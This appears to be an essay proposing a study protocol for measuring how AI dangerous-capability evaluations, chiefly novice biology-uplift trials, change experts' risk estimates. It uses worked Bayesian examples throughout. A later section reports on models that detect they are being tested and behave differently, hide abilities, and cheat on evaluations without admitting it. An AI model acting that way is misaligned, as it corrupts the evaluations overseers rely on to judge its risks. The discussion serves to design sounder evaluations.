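Interviews show how people think they use test results. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used AI benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. University researchers generally considered benchmarks a suitable measure of progress in their field. People who worked on products or policy often found them inadequate for important decisions, because the tests had unclear aims or did not resemble real use. Interviewees in every group could still use a score as a sign of which model was better.

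Someone who calls benchmarks inadequate may have good reasons for ignoring a score, but the score may also influence them more than they realise. The programmers' trial shows how wrong people can be about what affects them, and an interviewer who asks only afterwards has no earlier estimate to check the answer against.

No regulator appears to have published its estimates of a risk both before and after an AI evaluation. The closest example from an outside assessor is METR's review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. METR wrote that, on the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed after also considering its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model was automating research. METR wrote both judgements at the same time, after seeing all the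 evidence, and gave no probability for either.

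## A before-and-after study of an AI evaluation

Researchers could use existing methods from medicine and economics to measure how an AI evaluation changes beliefs. Nobody appears to have run a study with all the parts of the protocol proposed below. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest with its survey on the biology trial, but that survey had no comparison group.

### A claim that a trial can settle

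The study needs a claim that somebody can eventually mark true or false. "The model materially helps novices" is too vague, because the answer depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made no significant difference to the main result, though the answer there also depends on the measure.

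| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew human cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew human cells, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Someone who gave "material help" a 10% chance could have meant any of these measures.

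A better claim describes the trial that will settle it. One example is that, in a randomised trial of 320 novices, the share who grow human cells within eight weeks will be at least 10 percentage points higher with the model, its safeguards switched off, than with the internet alone. If 55% succeed without AI, a model that gave no help would meet this condition by luck about 4% of the time, while one that added 15 points would meet it more than 80% of the time.

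Growing cells is only one step towards making a virus. A claim about all three core tasks would be more relevant to the danger, but so few novices complete all three that a trial would need about 630 people to reliably detect a doubling of the completion rate. Whoever words the claim therefore has to choose between a more important result and one that an affordable trial can establish.

The evaluation can be much quicker than the trial. For example, testers could spend a few days giving the model written problems about cell-growing experiments that have gone wrong. The study then measures how much the results change people's expectations of the trial. Somebody has to commit to paying for the trial whatever the evaluation shows. If the trial goes ahead only when the model passes, nobody will learn whether people were right to be reassured when the model failed.

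### The proposed protocol

1. The researchers publish the claim, the test, the score that counts as a pass, and the plan for the trial that will settle the claim.
2. Before testing starts, each member of a panel privately estimates the probability that the claim is true. An independent body keeps the answers sealed.
3. Each member also forecasts the test result. They estimate the chance of a pass overall, the chance if the claim is true, and the chance if it is false.
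4. The person who will decide what to do about the model writes down their plan for a pass and for a failure, and the probability at which they would switch.
5. The testers run the evaluation and fill in a results packet whose format the researchers have already fixed.
6. The researchers randomly choose half the panel to read the packet at once. The other half wait a few days.
7. Before the waiting half read the packet, everyone gives a second estimate without discussing it. Those who have read it also say how likely they now think a pass was if the claim is true and if it is false.
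8. The waiting half read the packet and estimate again. The whole panel answers once more several weeks later, and the researchers record what the decision-maker did, when and why.

The forecasts in step 3 partly make up for the lack of a measured likelihood ratio. They show how strong each member considered the test before knowing which answer it would favour, although they don't provide the correct ratio. If a test produces a score rather than a pass or fail, members can give a forecast for each of several possible scores. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for repeats of the biology trial. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices completed the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did.

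Paying respondents for accuracy would give them only a weak incentive to report their true beliefs. Becker and colleagues offered forecasters $50 minus an amount that grew with the square of their error. Under that formula, someone who believes the probability is 10% but reports 15% loses 13 cents on average, which would hardly influence anyone who owns shares in the company.

For the packet, researchers could adapt *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological evaluations. Under this standard, a report should include a sample question and answer, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the methods testers used to bring out the model's abilities, the number of runs, the margin of error and the scores of human experts. Where details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest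 showing them to an independent body and publishing a statement from it.

The standard also covers the developer's conclusions about risk. In this study, the panel should not see those conclusions until after the second estimate, because arguments alone can change people's estimates, as they did at the Harvard event.

The half still waiting for the packet shows how much opinions change without it. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) also describes a design in which both groups receive information, but different information. In this study, the second group could read a packet about an older model. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the packets' contents, not to spending an hour reading about AI risk. But an older model's results are also evidence about the new one, so the comparison would miss part of the test's effect.

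Nobody responsible for a safety decision should be in the half that waits for the results, because delaying a warning could be dangerous. The delay also has to fit the developer's schedule. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a release.

The last round shows whether the change persists once people have had time to forget the number they wrote. By then everyone has read the packet, so there is no comparison group, and other events may have affected the answers.

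### A hypothetical panel

Suppose a panel of 40 people thinks the claim about growing cells has a 10% chance of being true. They put the chance of a pass at 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false.

Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 are true and 900 are false. The model passes in 80 of the true cases and 180 of the false ones, so 80 of the 260 passes (31%) are true. Of the 740 failures, 20 (3%) are true. A pass should raise the panel's belief that the claim is true from 10% to 31%, and a failure should lower it to 3%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 4, which is the pass rate for true claims (80%) divided by the pass rate for false ones (20%).

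Members should also have put the overall chance of a pass at 26%. Anyone who said 50% has given inconsistent forecasts, and the researchers can ask them to reconsider before testing begins.

Suppose the model passes and the members who read the packet report 15%. Their odds have risen from 0.111 to 0.176, so their implied likelihood ratio is 1.6, not 4. They may have been slow to change their minds, or the packet may have lowered their opinion of the test. The extra questions in step 7 help distinguish these explanations. If members now say that a pass was 60% likely if the claim is true and 38% likely if it is false, the ratio is 1.6, which is consistent with their answer of 15%. If they still say 80% and 20%, they have changed their minds less than their own estimates imply they should.

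Suppose the waiting half, who have not seen the packet, raise their estimate to 12% over the same days, perhaps because a rival company has published alarming results. Their ratio is then 1.2, and dividing the readers' ratio by it leaves a ratio of only 1.3 attributable to the packet.

The difference between 15% and 31% could affect safety. If the decision-maker had planned to add a safeguard above 20%, the panel would now advise leaving it out, although its own forecasts implied adding it.

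Forty people may be too few to measure such a small effect. If individual changes in log odds have a standard deviation of 1, a study with two groups of 20 would reliably detect an odds ratio of 4 but would usually miss one of 1.6. Detecting the smaller ratio would take about 75 people in each group.

### Stakes, leaks and selective release

Developers know the most about a model but may lose money if others think it is dangerous. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for relying mainly on its small staff survey to judge a model's autonomy. Outside critics who have publicly predicted disaster can also have a stake. The researchers can recruit most of the panel from elsewhere, keep answers anonymous and report developers' results separately.

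Sealed forecasts also make motivated reasoning easier to notice. If a developer gave the test a likelihood ratio of 4 beforehand, they can't dismiss a pass by calling the test worthless afterwards. They could call it worthless from the start, but then they couldn't cite a failure as reassurance.

A leak makes the test look less influential than it was. Suppose 16 of the 40 members have already heard that the model passed and start at 31%, while the rest start at 10%. The average first estimate is then 18%. If everyone ends at 31%, the average rises by 13 points, although news of the pass raised each member's estimate by 21. Asking members what they have heard, and sealing their estimates before any testing, would partly address this. These steps can't fully solve the problem for the developer's own staff, who may have used the model for weeks and formed an opinion that a questionnaire can't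 undo.

Selective release can make a reassuring result much weaker evidence. Suppose the developer secretly runs the hypothetical test on three versions of the model and publishes a failure if there is one. Assuming the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8³ = 49% if the claim is true and 1 − 0.2³ = 99% if it is false. The published failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.49, so it should lower the panel's estimate from 10% to 5%. A panel that didn't know about the other runs would lower its estimate too far, to 3%, even if it applied Bayes' rule correctly.

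The remedy is to register every planned run with an outside body and publish all the results. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state in advance which results would raise their assessment of the risk, because otherwise developers could change their criteria after seeing the results. Registration still relies on developers to be honest about unregistered runs. An independent tester with its own access to the model would be a better safeguard, but the developer usually controls that access.

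### One model and a few experts

All 40 panelists judge the same claim about one model, and the trial will eventually produce one result. If the claim turns out to be false, that result would be compatible with both the 15% and 31% estimates.

To find out which of those figures is the right response to a pass, researchers would need about 45 settled claims on which the model had passed. If 26% of tests end in a pass, they would need about 180 claims altogether. Claims about the same model aren't independent, since a model that helps people grow cells probably also helps them assemble DNA. Developers could pool their results, and researchers could add smaller claims that are cheaper to settle, but there is currently no way to get enough settled claims about the most serious risks.

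Jackson and colleagues report that few experts understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate against. A short questionnaire should at least be easier to fill in than a full risk model, which can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, according to Murray and colleagues.

In a small field, the experts are also likely to know each other. Suppose the 20 people who read the packet right away then discuss it in four groups of five, and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Their answers would provide only about as much information as 7 independent ones. Members of the waiting half may also hear about the result from a colleague, which would make the packet's effect look smaller than it is. Researchers can reduce this risk by assigning whole organisations to one half or the other.

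Discussion can still improve people's judgement, which is why the IDEA protocol that Murray and colleagues used includes it. The researchers could hold a discussion after everyone has read the packet and estimated alone, then ask for another estimate. This would separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the packet.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being tested. A panel should therefore forecast the chances of a pass, a failure and no verdict. If evaluators are three times as likely to reach no verdict when the claim is true as when it is false, that outcome should raise the panel's estimate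 that the claim is true from 10% to 25%.

It is unclear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. Knecht and colleagues found that mentioning being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then made it behave normally by adjusting its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness was measured. The packet should therefore specify whether testers checked only that the model recognised the test or also that its behaviour changed.

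Models can also pass by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it had tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. A written biology test may offer fewer ways to cheat than a hacking task, but a model with internet access might find the answers.

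The table shows how these problems would change the right response to the hypothetical test. The second row assumes that a quarter of the models that would help novices, and would otherwise pass, hide their ability. The third assumes that cheating raises the chance of a pass from 20% to 30% when the claim is false.

| How models behave | Chance of a pass if the claim is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
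|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the panel assumed | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Some hide their ability | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Some cheat | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| Both | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |

If both problems occur, a panel that raises its estimate from 10% to 15% after a pass is nearly right, and one that raises it to 31% has overreacted.

Testers can count cheating by reading the records of each run, and can report the score with and without the affected runs. Hidden ability is harder to deal with, because no current remedy guarantees that a model that fails a test lacks the ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators proper access and strengthening safeguards after release. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and adjusting a model's internal activity requires access that most outsiders lack.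 The trial that settles the claim may also be affected, because a model might infer that 160 people asking about the same cells are taking part in an experiment.

### Four possible outcomes

The same change in the panel's estimate can have several causes. The records from the protocol rule out some of them.

#### A large shift

Suppose the readers' probability estimate rises from 10% to 60% after a pass. Their implied likelihood ratio is 13.5, more than three times what they had forecast.

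- The packet may have contained stronger evidence than a bare pass. A model that solved every problem is more impressive than one that only just reached the pass mark. Forecasts for several possible scores would show whether members thought so beforehand.
- Readers may have overreacted, for instance to one alarming sample answer. Randomly leaving the sample out of some packets would test this.
- Members may have kept their first estimates artificially low because they knew that a test was coming, as Meads and Davenport feared clinicians might.
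- Other news may have arrived, in which case the waiting half should have moved too.
- Readers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Anonymous replies would reduce this but not rule it out.

#### No shift

An estimate that stays at 10% doesn't show that the test was useless.

- Members may have expected the result. If they thought the model was almost certain to pass whether or not the claim was true, a pass should hardly affect them.
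- They may have had a good reason to disregard the result, such as a packet showing that the testers used an earlier version of the model.
- They may have heard the result before giving their first estimate.
- They may not have read or understood the packet. A few factual questions would reveal this.
- The form may have offered only broad ranges, which can hide a real change.
- They may have been unwilling to change their minds. This is most plausible when a member forecast a strong test, still considers it strong and gives no reason for ignoring it.

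If the waiting half learned the result from colleagues, both halves could also revise their beliefs by similar amounts, and the packet would appear to have had no effect.

#### Shifts in opposite directions

If half of the readers go from 10% to 31% and the other half from 10% to 3%, their average change in log odds is almost zero. The researchers should therefore publish every pair of estimates as well as the average.

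- Readers may disagree about what the result means. After a failure, one may conclude that the model lacks the ability, while another sees signs in the packet that it recognised the test and suspects that it was hiding something.
- They may have understood the claim differently, which is less likely if it describes a specific trial.
- People who started high may have come down while people who started low went up, because each had heard the other's opinion or because their first answers were partly chance.
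- The changes may be random. If as many people in the waiting half also moved in each direction, the packet probably did not cause the split.
- Readers may be defending a side. Separate results for developers, critics and people with no stake would show whether the split follows those lines.

Some of these disagreements are useful. If two experts disagree because one suspects the AI has hidden abilities, testers know to look for those abilities next. The experts' sealed forecasts may already have shown this difference.

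#### A shift without a changed decision

Suppose the readers do go from 10% to 31%, but the developer releases the model exactly as planned.

- The decision-maker's threshold may have been 50%, so that neither estimate called for action.
- The developer may have already added the safeguard as a precaution.
- The developer may have made the decision before the results arrived. The dates in step 8 would show this.
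- The panel may have had no influence, or the decision-maker may have reached a different estimate from the same packet.
- Cost or competition may have outweighed the risk. The reasons recorded at the time are the best evidence of this, though a company may prefer to record others.
- The result may affect a later decision, such as whether to restrict the next model.

A changed decision needs equally careful interpretation, because the developer might have changed its plan anyway. The developer makes only one real decision, so nobody can observe what it would have done without the test. The researchers can ask every panel member to recommend an action and compare the two halves of the panel. That comparison is randomised, but a recommendation has no consequences for the person making it. Guyatt and colleagues had the same worry about doctors' stated plans.

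### Persuasive tests and valid tests

If a government funded the evaluations that change officials' minds the most, test designers would have a reason to make results dramatic. For example, officials might see two tests of the claim they initially give a 10% probability. The first is the written test with a likelihood ratio of 4, and they respond to it correctly. The second is a filmed demonstration in which a model talks a novice through an experiment. Models pass it 60% of the time if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, so it provides almost no evidence. But officials find it gripping, and raise their probability to 50% after a pass or lower it to 5% after a failure.

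| | Written test | Filmed demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate after a pass | 31% | 12% |
| Officials' estimate after a pass | 31% | 50% |
| Average size of shift, points | 11 | 23 |
| Brier score before the test | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score after the test | 0.075 | 0.165 |

The demonstration shifts officials' estimates about twice as far as the written test does and leaves them much less accurate than they were at the start (a lower Brier score is better). It would also score well on a measure of changed decisions, since an estimate of 50% crosses most thresholds. A developer that wanted to release its model could exploit the same weakness in these measures by choosing a weak test that the model was likely to fail, which would reassure officials.

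Funders could instead reward tests for moving people's beliefs closer to the truth, judged on claims that trials later settle. But those trials take months, and there will be few of them for years, so funders will still be tempted to reward the size of the shift. In the meantime, they could require designers to try each test on older models that have already been through a trial, starting with the models that Hong and colleagues gave to novices in 2025. If those models passed a test easily, its designers would have to explain convincingly why a newer model's pass should alarm anyone about novices completing the core tasks.
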